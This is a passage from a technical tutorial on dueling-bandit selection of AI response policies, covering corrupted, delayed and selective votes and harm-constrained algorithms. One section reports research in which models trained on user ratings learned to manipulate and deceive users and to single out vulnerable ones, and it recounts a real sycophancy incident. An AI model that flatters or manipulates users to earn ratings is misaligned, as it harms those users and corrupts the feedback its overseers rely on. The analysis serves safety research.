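A *Condorcet winner* beats every other arm with more than half the votes. There is none here.

A *Borda winner* is the arm with the highest average win rate against the other arms. Here it is the guide, which averages 60%, while the prover and the cheat-sheet average 45% each. A Borda winner always exists, apart from ties, but which arm wins depends on what else is in the catalogue. If the operator removes the cheat-sheet, the prover becomes the winner, even though students' preferences between the prover and the guide haven't changed.

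A *von Neumann winner* is a lottery over arms that no single arm beats on average. In this cycle, it uses the prover half the time, the guide a third of the time and the cheat-sheet a sixth of the time. Against the guide, for example, the prover's 10-point lead over an even split, weighted by a half, cancels the cheat-sheet's 30-point deficit, weighted by a sixth. Such a lottery always exists, and it doesn't change if the operator adds an arm that loses to it. But it may change a student's teaching style from one question to the next. It also keeps using every persona in the mixture, so the operator has to check the harm rate of the whole lottery.

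Best-response regret fits this last definition because it is zero in a given context exactly when the selector's lottery is a von Neumann winner. Saha and Schapire's *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits* gives an algorithm for general preferences with best-response regret of order $K\sqrt T$. The algorithm uses an *offline regression oracle*, which fits a model to a stored batch of votes, as ordinary machine-learning software does. Earlier methods needed an online oracle, like the one in inverse-gap weighting, and such oracles are often impractical for complex models. The bound also depends on how accurate the offline fit is.

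With six response policies and 10,000 rounds, $K\sqrt T$ is 600. The worst possible best-response regret is 5,000, because a win rate can exceed one half by at most one half. This ratio is much smaller than 6,700 out of 20,000, but the two are not directly comparable because the units differ and 600 leaves out the fitted model's error. The bound also grows linearly with the number of policies $K$, while Sta'D's grows only with $\sqrt{\log K}$, because a selector that allows for arbitrary preference cycles can infer less about one pair of policies from comparisons of another.

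## When human feedback is wrong, missing or misleading

The regret bounds assume that every vote follows the Bradley-Terry preference model. This model treats a good deal of inconsistency as ordinary randomness, including the votes of the 45% of novices in the running example who choose A although B has the higher utility for them. But it doesn't account for people who click the wrong button, are paid to vote for one company's model, or vote only when annoyed. Some of these problems only slow the selector down, while others make it settle on the wrong response policy.

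### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose the selector receives the opposite of the user's true vote with probability $r$, whoever is voting and whatever they saw. If $p$ is the true share of votes for B, the observed share is

$$q=(1-r)p+r(1-p)=r+(1-2r)p,$$

and therefore

$$q-\tfrac12=(1-2r)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

As long as $r$ is below one half, B stays ahead, but its lead shrinks to $1-2r$ times its original size. The number of votes needed for a close comparison grows with the inverse square of the lead, so it is multiplied by about $1/(1-2r)^2$. That is 1.6 times as many votes at $r=0.1$, four times at 0.25 and 25 times at 0.4.

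At $r=0.25$, the number of comparisons of A and B among novices rises from 740 to about 3,000, and A gives novices about 59 harmful answers during the test instead of 15. The error rate would be 25% if half the users clicked at random and the rest clicked correctly, because a random click is wrong half the time.

Errors at a constant rate $r$ also make utility differences look smaller than they are. At $r=0.25$, a true difference of 0.2 looks like 0.1, and a difference of 3 looks like 1. An operator who knows $r$ can correct this by replacing $\sigma(z)$ with $r+(1-2r)\sigma(z)$ in the regression. The corrected curve is flatter, which at $r=0.25$ halves $\kappa$ and doubles the standard bound of $d\sqrt T/\kappa$. To estimate $r$, the operator can occasionally include pairs with an obvious winner and count the mistakes, although people probably make more mistakes on harder pairs.

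Error rates may also fall as users gain experience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, assume that the error in round $t$ is at most of order $t^{\rho-1}$, and give an algorithm with regret of order $\max\{\sqrt T,\,T^\rho\}$, up to logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, this maximum is 100 if errors shrink as $1/\sqrt t$, the same as without errors, but 1,000 if they shrink only as $t^{-1/4}$. The result applies to arms on a continuous scale, such as a setting for answer length, not to a short list of response policies. It also requires errors to shrink over the whole run, which may not happen in a service where new users keep arriving.

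### Errors that favor one side

Voting errors can reverse the ranking of A and B when the error rate depends on which answer the voter prefers. Suppose some novices prefer B's step-by-step answer but click on A because they skim and A is easier to take in, while novices who prefer A always vote for it. If 55% of novices prefer B, A takes the lead once just over 9% of them vote for A by mistake. Collecting more votes then increases the selector's confidence in A instead of correcting the error.

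The error rate can also depend on the user alone. For example, suppose there are two equally large groups, and one casts 60% of its votes for A while the other casts 65% for B. B then gets 52.5% of all votes. If a quarter of the second group's votes for each option flip to the other, B's share falls to 57.5% in that group and 48.8% overall. A selector that estimates each group's preferences separately would still rank A and B correctly for both groups, but one that pools the votes would pick A.

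*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a correction for flip rates that vary between examples. It fits a second model to predict the probability of a flip and adjusts the training loss accordingly. In theory, the corrected loss on flipped data has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean data. The convergence result requires an accurate initial model of the true preferences, which a selector usually lacks. If B receives 44% of the votes, that could mean that 44% of users prefer B, or that 55% do and a fifth of those users' votes flip. The operator needs outside evidence to tell which is true, such as a second vote from the same users on the same pair.

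The correction applies to fine-tuning a language model on stored pairs, and nobody seems to have tested it in a selector.

### An adversary with a budget

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) limits only the number of errors and does not model how they arise. An adversary sees the displayed pair and the user's true vote, then decides whether to flip the vote. It can flip at most $C$ votes in $T$ rounds. The paper's algorithm, RCDB, changes the regression by giving votes unequal weights.

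1. Fit the feature weights by regularized logistic regression, multiplying each vote's term by its weight $w_s$.
2. Use these estimates to choose a pair by MaxPairUCB's rule.
3. Receive the vote, which the adversary may have flipped.
4. Give the vote the weight

$$w_t=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\alpha}{\|z_t\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}}\right\},\qquad \Sigma_t=\lambda I+\kappa\sum_{s<t}w_s z_s z_s^\top,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sqrt d}{C\sqrt\kappa}.$$

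The denominator in step 4 is the width of the pair, which is large when earlier votes have hardly tested its feature difference. One more vote on such a pair, honest or flipped, can move the estimate a long way. The weight limits the pull of any single vote to $\alpha$, so all $C$ flipped votes together shift the estimate by at most $\alpha C=\sqrt{d/\kappa}$, about as much as the ordinary randomness in the votes might. The weight depends only on the pairs shown, and RCDB does not try to detect false votes, so an honest vote on an unfamiliar pair loses as much weight as a flipped one.

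That loss is the price of the protection, and it appears as a second term in the regret bound:

$$R_T\lesssim\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}+\frac{dC}{\kappa},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Some earlier methods for numerical rewards had a bound of order $dC\sqrt T$, in which corruption multiplies the whole regret. With seven features, 10,000 rounds, 20 corrupted observations and $\kappa$ left out, that comes to 14,000, while the additive form gives 840.

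Even so, the additive term is large. In the tutoring-sized problem with $d=7$ and $\kappa=0.105$, each corrupted vote adds about 67 to the bound before constants, although a single round can add at most 2 to the actual regret. The bound without corruption was 6,700, so flipping 100 votes, or 1% of the total, doubles it. With 200 flipped votes, the bound reaches 20,000, which is the worst possible regret, so it no longer guarantees anything.

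RCDB's bound is useful when an operator expects a few deliberate false votes but can't say where they will fall. It is the wrong choice for ordinary carelessness. If a quarter of all votes flip at random, $C$ is about 2,500 and the bound is over 170,000, while treating the same errors as random noise with a known rate gives a bound of 13,300.

### Is the cost avoidable?

Di and colleagues prove that regret of order $dC$ is mostly unavoidable when an adversary can corrupt $C$ votes. In their example, one of $d$ arms is better than the rest, which are tied. The adversary replaces the vote with a coin toss the first $C$ times the good arm takes part. Each round compares two arms, so after $Cd/4$ rounds at least half the arms have appeared fewer than $C$ times. If the good arm is among them, the votes have given the selector no information about it, and the selector's regret is already of order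 $dC$.

The lower bound also contains the factor $1/\kappa$, but only because the proof uses a preference curve that has slope $\kappa$ everywhere near a tie. The logistic curve is much steeper there. RCDB-S, a second algorithm in the same paper, uses the estimated slope for each pair and removes $1/\kappa$ from the term that grows with $T$. If features have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most $B$, its bound is of order

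$$dB^{1.5}\sqrt T+\frac{dBC}{\kappa}+d^2B^2\Big(\frac1{\kappa^2}+\frac B\kappa\Big).$$

The corruption term still contains $1/\kappa$ because the adversary can wait for lopsided pairs, where the slope is small. The last term doesn't grow with $T$, but it is about 650,000 for seven features and utility differences up to 4. In that case, without corruption, RCDB-S has the better bound only after about three million rounds.

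### Choosing the budget

RCDB requires the number of false votes, $C$, in advance. An operator who doesn't know it can substitute a tolerance $\bar C$. The bound then holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$ as long as the true number stays below the tolerance, but there is no guarantee if it goes over. Setting $\bar C$ to $\sqrt T$ keeps the clean rate up to a constant, but that tolerates only 100 false votes in 10,000. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He and colleagues that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data cannot also keep regret sublinear once a strong adversary can corrupt on the order of $\sqrt T$ rounds. More protection therefore increases regret even when there is no attack.

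The weights can also disadvantage small groups of users. With $d=7$, $\kappa=0.105$, $B=1$ and a tolerance of 100, $\alpha$ is about 0.08. The first vote on a new feature difference of length 1 then counts as about 8% of a full vote, and new votes on the same difference count fully only after about 2,600 have been cast. Experts who dominate the traffic would reach that number reasonably soon, but a group that sends one request in a hundred would cast only 100 votes in the whole run. In *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, Oh (2026) urges practitioners to check that a related method doesn't filter out legitimate minority feedback as adversarial noise.

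The weighting helped in simulations. Di and colleagues tested four attacks and averaged ten runs for each, using five features, 32 arms and 2,000 rounds, with 45 false votes. One attack flipped the first 45 votes and another flipped votes at random. A third flipped only votes that agreed with the true preference, so all the early feedback was wrong. The last made one poor arm win every comparison it entered. RCDB had the lowest regret under each attack, even though the researchers tuned the competing algorithms separately for every attack. MaxPairUCB picks pairs by the same rule as RCDB but had higher regret, which suggests that the weights were responsible for RCDB's lower regret. CoLSTIM did worst when the adversary promoted a poor arm.

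In another test, the number of false votes at the start of the run ranged from 20 to 200, and regret rose roughly in a straight line with it, as the theorem predicts. But for the main test's settings, the theorem's bound is about 25,000 before constants, while regret as the paper defines it cannot exceed 16,000. The measured robustness is therefore much better than the theorem guarantees. The users were also synthetic, and the selector knew how many votes the adversary would flip.

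### Results since RCDB

In later work, Kim, Lee and Yun (2026) extend the same weighting to ratings of single answers in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*. Their algorithm updates its estimate once per rating without storing old ones. They measure regret in expected ratings, which for thumbs means the approval rate. Their $\kappa$ is the inverse of the one used here. After conversion, with seven features, 10,000 thumbs and utilities between −2 and 2, the bound without corruption is about 820 before constants, compared with a worst possible regret of about 7,600. Each false thumb still adds 74 to the bound, so almost all the improvement is in the part that doesn't depend on corruption.

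Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that maximizes the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in RCDB's weights. When only the worst 5% count, the clean term in the bound rises 4.5-fold and the corruption term 20-fold. False votes do more damage here because few rounds carry information about rare bad outcomes.

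*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) drops the context, which shows how much of the regret from false votes is due to context. Its method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one for each position in the pair, and each copy counts a lost comparison as a loss. With a suitable algorithm for the copies, $C$ false votes add only about $C$ to the regret, measured in win rates.

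| Result | Feedback and regret | Added by $C$ false votes |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gaillard | pairs, no context; win rates | $C$ |
| Di and colleagues | pairs with context; utility | $dC/\kappa$ |
| Oh | pairs with context, late votes; utility | $dC$, with $\kappa$ treated as a constant |
| Kim and colleagues | single ratings; expected rating | $d(1+1/\kappa)C$ |
| Ni and Lai | pairs; average over the worst share $\alpha$ | $dC/(\kappa\alpha)$ |

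### Late votes and missing votes

A student may not know which explanation was better until the exam. While the selector waits, it keeps choosing without that vote. Oh's algorithm, RCDP-UCB, calculates each weight as soon as it has chosen the pair, and counts pending comparisons when it decides what to explore, so it doesn't repeat a test whose result is still on its way. The regret bound becomes

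$$d\big(\sqrt T+C+D\big),$$

where $D$ is the average delay in rounds if delays are random. If an adversary picks the delays, $D$ is the square root of their total. In a run of 10,000 rounds, an average random delay of 100 rounds doubles the clean bound. In Oh's simulations, with 25 false votes and delays of about that length, RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB. The selector again received the corruption and delay budgets in advance.

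The same algorithm can use information that appears only after the choice, such as the answer's length, by learning to predict it from the information available beforehand. This suits response policies because their text doesn't exist yet when the selector chooses.

Many votes never arrive. If 20% of users vote regardless of what they saw or which answer they prefer, the missing votes only slow the comparison. The 740 comparisons of A and B take 3,700 rounds, and A produces about 74 harmful answers in that time.

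Selective voting is much worse. Suppose novices who prefer A vote 30% of the time, perhaps because a short answer leaves them time to click, while those who prefer B vote 20% of the time. B's share of the votes falls from 55% to 45%, and A looks like the winner. The selector can correct for different response rates between experts and novices because each user's group is known. When the decision to vote depends on the preference itself, the recorded votes alone aren't enough to correct the bias. One remedy is to press a small random sample of users harder for an answer.

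### When users disagree

Pooling can give the wrong result even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose 70% of users prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and the remaining 30% prefer B by 4. A's share of the votes is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-4)\approx0.517,$$

so A wins with about 52%. But B's mean utility is higher by $0.3\times4-0.7\times1=0.5$. After about 6,300 votes, the Hoeffding calculation would give 95% confidence that A is ahead in votes, and the selector would keep showing the response policy with the lower mean utility.

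The minority can't change this by preferring B more strongly, because each member already votes for B 98% of the time. Even if the minority preferred B by 100 units, A would still win 51.2% of the votes.

Separate estimates for each user recover some of the lost information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks B 98% of the time has a larger utility difference than someone who picks A 73% of the time. This comparison assumes that everyone's votes are equally noisy for the same utility difference. A careful reader with a mild preference can vote the same way as a careless one with a strong preference. Personalization makes the problem less urgent, since each group can get the response policy it likes, but the operator still needs a common scale when one policy has to serve everybody.

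### How often do people agree?

The two judges in the tutoring study agreed on about 70% of pairs, and other measurements are similar. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that the people whose comparisons trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group of hired labelers about 77% of the time. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) found that votes by visitors to a public website matched experts' judgments 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90% of pairs. These figures predate current models, and agreement is probably lower where the answers have become closer in quality.

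An agreement rate alone doesn't show why people disagree. By the calculation used for the tutoring judges, 73% agreement would correspond to a utility difference of about 1.6. The same rate could also arise if everyone had the same clear preference and 16% of votes were mistakes, or if voters were perfectly consistent but had different tastes. The selector should collect more votes in the first two cases and learn separate preferences in the last. Asking the same person about the same pair again helps distinguish noise from differences in taste.

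Display order is a simpler problem because randomizing it removes most of the bias. Suppose being shown first is worth 0.5 units of utility, so the first of two equal answers wins 62% of the time. If B always appeared first to novices, it would win 67% of their votes against A, and if it always appeared second, only 43%. With a random order it wins 54.7%, almost the true figure. Algorithms such as CoLSTIM that pick a leader and a challenger need care, because if the leader always appears first on the screen, the bias helps it stay the leader.

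Randomizing the order of answers doesn't remove a preference for long ones, because length depends on the response policy. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) added differences in length and formatting to the regression on Chatbot Arena votes. Length was by far the strongest of these factors, and controlling for it changed the rankings of several models. A selector could make the same adjustment, but its designers would have to decide how much of the effect is bias, since some answers are longer because they include a warning that a novice needs.

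### Votes that reward harm

Even votes that accurately report what users prefer can mislead, because users may prefer answers that are bad for them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by a judge model helped in some settings but backfired in others, leading to subtler manipulation.

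A selector can't invent a manipulative tactic, because it doesn't change the response policies, but it can learn which users to target if a policy on the list already uses one. Suppose the operator adds a policy that agrees with whatever the user says. Most users prefer B to the agreeable policy by 1 unit, but 2% prefer the agreeable policy by 3 units. A pooled selector would drop the agreeable policy, since it wins only 28% of votes against B. If a selector's shared prior includes both types of user, four straight votes for the agreeable policy are enough for it to infer that a user probably belongs to the 2%. From then on, the selector will show that user the agreeable policy, and its regret will be low.

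The overall harm rate can hide this, as it did when novices were rare. If agreeable answers harm these users 5% of the time, ten times the limit, and all other answers are harmful 0.3% of the time, the overall rate is 0.39%, still below the 0.5% limit.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs up and down from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but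 the offline evaluations looked good, the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

The thumbs ratings affected training, a step that a selector doesn't have. The A/B test is closer to what a selector does. Like a two-armed bandit, it compares two fixed versions by users' reactions, but a bandit would also have moved traffic towards the version users liked. According to OpenAI, users' reactions favored the release.

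RCDB would not help in either case. No adversary flipped a vote, so $C$ is zero, and a more accurate estimate of what users like would only make the selector more likely to make the wrong choice.

The running example shows why no algorithm can fix this using votes alone. Imagine a second world in which B is harmful to novices 2% of the time and A 0.4% of the time, the reverse of the original table. Utilities are the same in both worlds, and so are the votes if novices don't notice the harm. A selector that learns only from votes must therefore show each response policy as often, on average, in one world as in the other. For any mixture of A and B, the harm rates in the two worlds add up to 2.4%, so at least one is 1.2% or more. To stay within 0.5% in both, the selector would have to show the fallback in at least 64% of positions, however many votes it collected. A separate harm signal, such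 as reviewer labels or an automated detector, would distinguish the two worlds even if some of the labels were wrong.

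## Limiting harm at every response

Even if the selector receives a harm label for each answer as well as feedback on its quality, the operator must decide whether the 0.5% harm limit applies to every choice or to the whole run. These two options can have very different effects on novices.

| What the operator limits | Meaning in the running example | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of every response policy shown | Novices never get A | Up to 0.5% of answers are harmful |
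| Expected harm of every random choice, in its context | Novices can get A if the selector uses C often enough | A novice who happens to get A faces a 2% risk |
| Average harm over contexts | Low harm among experts makes room for more among novices | One group bears most of the harm |
| Expected total harm | An expected 50 harmful answers in 10,000, at most | Most of them come early, or an unlucky run has more |
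| Actual number of harmful answers, with high probability | No more than 50 in 95% of possible runs | Most of them come early or reach one group |
| Loss relative to a baseline | Users lose little utility compared with always getting C | Users like answers that harm them |

A per-round constraint, which papers call *stage-wise*, must hold at every choice. It can apply to each response policy shown or to the selector's random choice among them. The next section covers limits on total harm and on loss relative to a baseline.

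### Averages and groups

In the earlier example with nine experts for every novice, showing everyone A gave an average harm rate of 0.47%. That meets a 0.5% limit on the average, even though the rate for novices is 2%, four times the limit. In 10,000 requests, the 1,000 novices get about 20 harmful answers, while a separate 0.5% limit for novices would allow five. The selector in that example couldn't identify novices, but an average limit wouldn't require it to treat them differently even if it could. Experts contribute only 0.27 percentage points to the average, so the harm rate among novices could reach 2.3% before the average exceeded the limit. Under the average limit, the selector could compare A with B on novices as often as it needed to.

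Separate limits protect only the groups that the features describe. B's harm rate of 0.4% among novices could itself be an average of 15% on the 2% of questions about medicines and 0.1% on the rest. If the features don't identify questions about medicines, a limit for each context won't protect the novices who ask them.

Dueling feedback adds a choice about how to apply the harm limit, because both displayed answers count. For a novice, showing A with C has a harm rate of 1.05% per answer, while showing C twice has a rate of 0.1%. A limit of 0.5% per answer therefore allows A with C in 42% of rounds if the rest show C twice. If the operator instead limits the chance that a user sees any harmful answer in a round to 0.5%, the share falls to 16%. If every displayed response policy must meet the limit by itself, A can't appear at all.

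### Optimism about reward, caution about harm

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, use separate models for reward and harm. In the basic version, both are linear in the features:

$$r(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a),\qquad h(x,a)=\mu^\top\phi(x,a).$$

After each answer, the selector observes a noisy numerical reward and a noisy harm score. Average reward and average harm both lie between 0 and 1. The operator knows the harm limit $\tau$ and has a fallback available in every context, with known reward $r_0$ and known harm rate $h_0$ below $\tau$.

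Their algorithm for the stricter limit, LC-LUCB, works as follows in each round.

1. Fit both models to the data so far by regularized least squares.
2. For each action, add an error bar to the estimated harm. The known harm rate of the fallback removes some of the uncertainty.
3. Keep only the actions whose upper estimate of harm is at most $\tau$. The fallback always remains.
4. Among these, choose the action with the highest estimated reward plus $\alpha$ times its error bar, where

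$$\alpha=1+\frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-h_0}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the harm model's error bars are valid in every round, and then every chosen action meets the limit.

The factor $\alpha$ enlarges the reward bonus to compensate for step 3, which may exclude the best action while its harm is still uncertain. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule works because the best action is always a candidate, so the chosen action's optimistic score is at least the best action's true reward. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the larger bonus preserves this inequality even when the best action is excluded. If the utilities in the running example are treated as rewards, the fallback has $r_0=0$ and $\tau-h_0=0.004$, so $\alpha$ is 501. With a bonus that large, the selector would choose among the permitted actions almost entirely by how uncertain their rewards are. An operator could reduce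 the bonus without affecting the safety guarantee, which depends only on the harm estimates, but the proof of low regret would no longer apply.

A more serious problem for response policies is that the strict version needs a set of actions that is *star-convex* around the fallback, meaning that every point on the straight line from the fallback to any other action is also available. With a drug dose, for example, the selector can raise the dose slightly, observe the harm, and use the result to decide whether a larger step is safe. But there is no response policy one tenth of the way from C to A. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the strict problem has no solution when the arms are separate and share no information. The selector learns nothing about A's harm rate from showing C, and showing A to find out may already break the limit.

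### Mixing with the fallback

The selector can instead choose at random and limit the expected harm of that choice. It may then show a response policy whose harm rate is uncertain, provided it does so rarely enough. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for separate arms, OPB, calculates an upper estimate of harm $\bar h_a$ and an optimistic reward for each arm, then finds the probabilities with the highest optimistic reward whose expected upper estimate of harm is at most $\tau$. This never requires more than two arms. If it mixes A with the fallback, the largest permitted share of A is

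$$p_A=\frac{\tau-h_0}{\bar h_A-h_0}.$$

With the fallback at 0.1%, a limit of 0.5% and an upper estimate of 2% for A,

$$p_A=\frac{0.5-0.1}{2-0.1}\approx21\%.$$

The share grows as evidence lowers the upper estimate.

| Upper estimate of A's harm rate | Largest share of A |
|---|---|
| 100% (no evidence) | 0.4% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.6% | 80% |
| 0.5% or less | 100% |

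For experts, A's true harm rate is 0.3%, so with enough data the upper estimate will fall below 0.5% and the selector can use A all the time. For novices, the true rate is 2%. A valid upper estimate can't fall below that, so A's share stays at or below 21% however long the selector runs.

B gives novices a better outcome than A. Suppose the upper estimates of harm are 2% for A and 0.6% for B, with optimistic rewards of 0.9 and 0.85. Mixing A with C gives an expected reward of about 0.19. Mixing B with C allows the selector to use B 80% of the time and raises the expected reward to 0.68, so OPB chooses B and C. Once B's upper estimate of harm falls to 0.5%, the selector can drop C.

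Early learning can be extremely slow because a small share of requests produces few harm labels, so the upper estimate barely moves. OPB's error bar after $n$ answers is $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta')/n}$, where $\delta'$ is the error probability allowed for each estimate. In a run of 10,000 requests at 95% confidence, with only A and C available and the upper estimate capped at 100%, the selector shows A about 40 times if A's answers turn out harmless. The formula gives the same error bar to a response policy with a 0.3% harm rate as to one that causes harm half the time. Error bars designed for rare events, covered in a later section, would be narrower.

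Testing response policies before deployment also helps, because a reviewer sees the harmful answers instead of a user. If about 150 test answers from A include no harmful ones, the upper estimate of A's harm rate is 2% with 95% confidence. The selector could then start by choosing A 21% of the time instead of 0.4%.

When the context is more than a few labeled groups, Pacchiano and colleagues use a linear version called OPLB. It applies the same idea to the average features of each random choice. Finding the best probabilities can be computationally intractable, but with three response policies an operator could check a fine grid of them.

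Both OPB and OPLB limit the risk before the random draw. A novice who draws A still faces a 2% risk, and the other novices' safer answers don't reduce it. The limit therefore suits an operator who cares about the share of harmful answers among similar users, but it isn't enough for one who must justify each answer separately.

### The cost of a small safety gap

The *safety gap* $\tau-h_0$ is the limit minus the fallback's harm rate. It determines how much reward the selector loses through uncertainty about harm.

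Suppose the best response policy is truly safe but its upper estimate exceeds the limit by $e$. The mixing formula then allows a share of $(\tau-h_0)/(\tau-h_0+e)$, and the fallback fills the remaining positions. Since the fallback's reward is at most $1-r_0$ below the best, the expected loss is at most

$$\frac{e}{\tau-h_0+e}(1-r_0)\;\le\;\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-h_0}\,e.$$

With a gap of 0.4 percentage points and $r_0=0$, the multiplier is $1/0.004=250$. If the upper estimate is 0.1 points too high, the selector uses the fallback 20% of the time. With a gap of 4 points, the same excess would make it use the fallback about 2% of the time.

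Regret here is the reward lost compared with the best choice that meets the harm limit. Adding up the error bars over a run gives the regret bounds.

| Algorithm | What must meet the limit | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB | every action, with high probability | $\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-h_0}\right)d\sqrt T$ |
| OPLB | every random choice, in expectation | $\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-h_0}\right)d\sqrt T$ |
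| OPB | every random choice, in expectation; $K$ separate arms | $\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-h_0}\right)\sqrt{KT}$ |

For three response policies and 10,000 requests, $\sqrt{KT}$ is 173, but the factor of 250 raises the OPB bound to about 43,000, which exceeds the worst possible regret of 10,000. With the theorem's constants and 95% confidence, the bound drops below the worst possible regret only after about a billion requests. A better fallback reduces the factor, which would be 50 if C had a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.

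Some of this cost is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with separate arms, some problem forces regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt{(K-1)T}}{27},\;\frac{1-r_0}{21(\tau-h_0)^2}\right\},$$

if the run is long enough. In the running example the second term is about 3,000, but the theorem then requires a run of about 1.4 million rounds. They prove a similar bound for linear models and conclude that learning is impossible in the worst case if $1/(\tau-h_0)$ is of order $\sqrt T$ or more and the fallback's reward is at most one half. Ignoring constants, a factor of 250 puts runs of up to about 62,500 requests in that range. Whether the squared gap in the lower bound is the right dependence remains open.

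Their simulations use much wider gaps. One test of OPB has four arms with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and harm rates of 0, 40%, 50% and 20%. Averaged over ten runs, the algorithm met harm limits of 80% and 20% and approached the best permitted reward. Regret was higher under the 20% limit, but even there the multiplier is only 4.5. In tests with continuous sets of actions, LC-LUCB met the limit and had lower regret than an earlier Thompson-sampling method by Moradipari and colleagues. These results support the predicted effect of the gap but don't show how the algorithms behave when harm rates are fractions of a percent.

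An operator can also set separate limits for several kinds of harm, such as dangerous medical advice and leaked private data. The bound then depends on the smallest safety gap, and with $m$ limits OPB needs to mix at most $m+1$ arms.

### When harm is not linear in the features

A linear harm model can't learn that an answer is dangerous only when several conditions occur together, unless the operator supplies that combination as a feature. Pacchiano and colleagues extend the mixing method to other models, with regret that depends on the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It measures how long a learner can keep encountering situations it can't predict from earlier ones. Formally, it is the length of the longest sequence in which, at each step, some pair of candidate functions nearly agrees on all the earlier situations but disagrees noticeably on the next one.

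The eluder dimension is close to the number of features for linear functions, but it can be far larger for other models. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 question types is dangerous, and which one is unknown. Testing a safe type rules out only that type, so nearly every new type could be the dangerous one. The eluder dimension is then about 10,000, although the natural logarithm of the number of candidate functions, another common measure of complexity, is only 9.2.

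*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2026) gives a regret bound that does not depend on the eluder dimension. Its algorithm, CS-UCCB, uses ordinary models fitted to stored data.

1. Fit a reward model and a harm model to all earlier rounds.
2. Keep every candidate harm function whose predictions on those rounds are close enough to the fitted model's.
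3. In the current context, allow only random choices whose expected harm is within the limit under every function still on the list.
4. Among these, maximize the predicted reward plus two bonuses. One favors response policies that the selector's earlier rules would rarely have shown in this context. The other favors those whose harm rate is uncertain, and includes the factor $1/(\tau-h_0)$.

With high probability, every random choice meets the limit from the first round, in every context. Hu and colleagues explicitly reject an average over contexts because low risk for one user could offset excessive risk for another. Their regret bound is of order

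$$\sqrt{KT}+\frac{\sqrt T}{\tau-h_0},$$

ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the models. The safety gap still matters. In the running example, the second term alone is 25,000 after 10,000 requests.

The result also requires the class of candidate harm functions to be not too complex and to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions themselves imply a small eluder dimension, and they give a counterexample showing that low complexity without convexity isn't enough. The method therefore gives a sharper analysis for models whose harm predictions generalize reasonably well, but it doesn't make it easy to find one dangerous type of question.

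### Limits on realized harm

A limit on expected harm doesn't account for how much severity varies between answers. If harm is scored from 0 to 1, a response policy whose answers always score 0.1 has the same expected harm as one whose answers score 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead require the score that actually occurs to stay below a threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$ in each round. Their action is a number from 0 to 1, like a dose, which scales the reward, the harm and the noise in both. An action is acceptable if

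$$g(\text{dose})\left(\text{expected harm at full dose}+s\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)\le\text{threshold}.$$

Here $g$ is a known increasing function and $s$ bounds the size of the noise. For $\delta=1\%$, the added margin is about three times $s$. Because a zero dose does no harm, the algorithm needs no separate fallback. Its regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, times a factor that grows as the threshold shrinks.

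Dragazis and Pacchiano tested the method on synthetic data and on measurements from lithium-ion batteries, where current was the dose and temperature was the harm. The harm score exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24%, depending on the threshold, for a baseline that limited only expected harm. They note that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the baseline wasn't designed to control individual outcomes.

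The approach doesn't carry over directly to a list of response policies, because the policies have no common dose. It also adds little unless reviewers grade severity. If the label only records whether an answer was harmful, the actual score is 0 or 1, so keeping it below any threshold under 1 with probability $1-\delta$ just means keeping the harm rate at or below $\delta$.

Another approach is Thompson sampling with separate safety outcomes, which *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) tested on a synthetic problem and on video transcoding.

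### When the assumptions fail

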